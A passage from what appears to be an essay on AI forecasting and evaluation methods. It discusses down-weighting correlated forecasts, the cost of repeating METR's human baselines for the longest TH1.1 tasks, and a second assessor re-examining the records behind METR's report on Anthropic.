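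A third option is to give less weight to forecasts that depend on each other. Suppose ten forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.8, an eleventh has an independent error, and each has a typical error of two years. An ordinary average gives the independent forecast 9% of the weight and has a typical error of 1.7 years. The best weighting gives it 45% and reduces the typical error to 1.3 years.

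This requires guessing the correlation, but a wrong guess may do little harm. If the true correlation were 0.2, the 45% weighting's error would be only about one month larger than the ordinary average's. The greater danger is that an independent forecast may be bad. An analyst who rewards independence without checking accuracy could give nearly half the weight to a forecaster who ignored the best data.

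A second human baseline would test METR's data most directly. METR had estimated rather than measured the length of 26 of TH1.1's longest tasks. If they take 15 hours on average, hiring three people for each at $50 an hour would cost about $58,500 in wages. Single attempts vary widely, but 78 successful ones would show, to within roughly 15%, how much too long or too short METR's estimates for those tasks were as a group. METR would have to show private tasks to more people, which raises the risk of the tasks leaking into training data. Hiring people for the longer tasks in the update by Kinniment and colleagues would cost far more.

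A second assessor could also examine the private records behind METR's report on Anthropic. METR's work took about half a year of one person's time. A research institute or a government could afford to repeat it, but Anthropic would have to agree, and the second team would learn more if it could choose which records to see.
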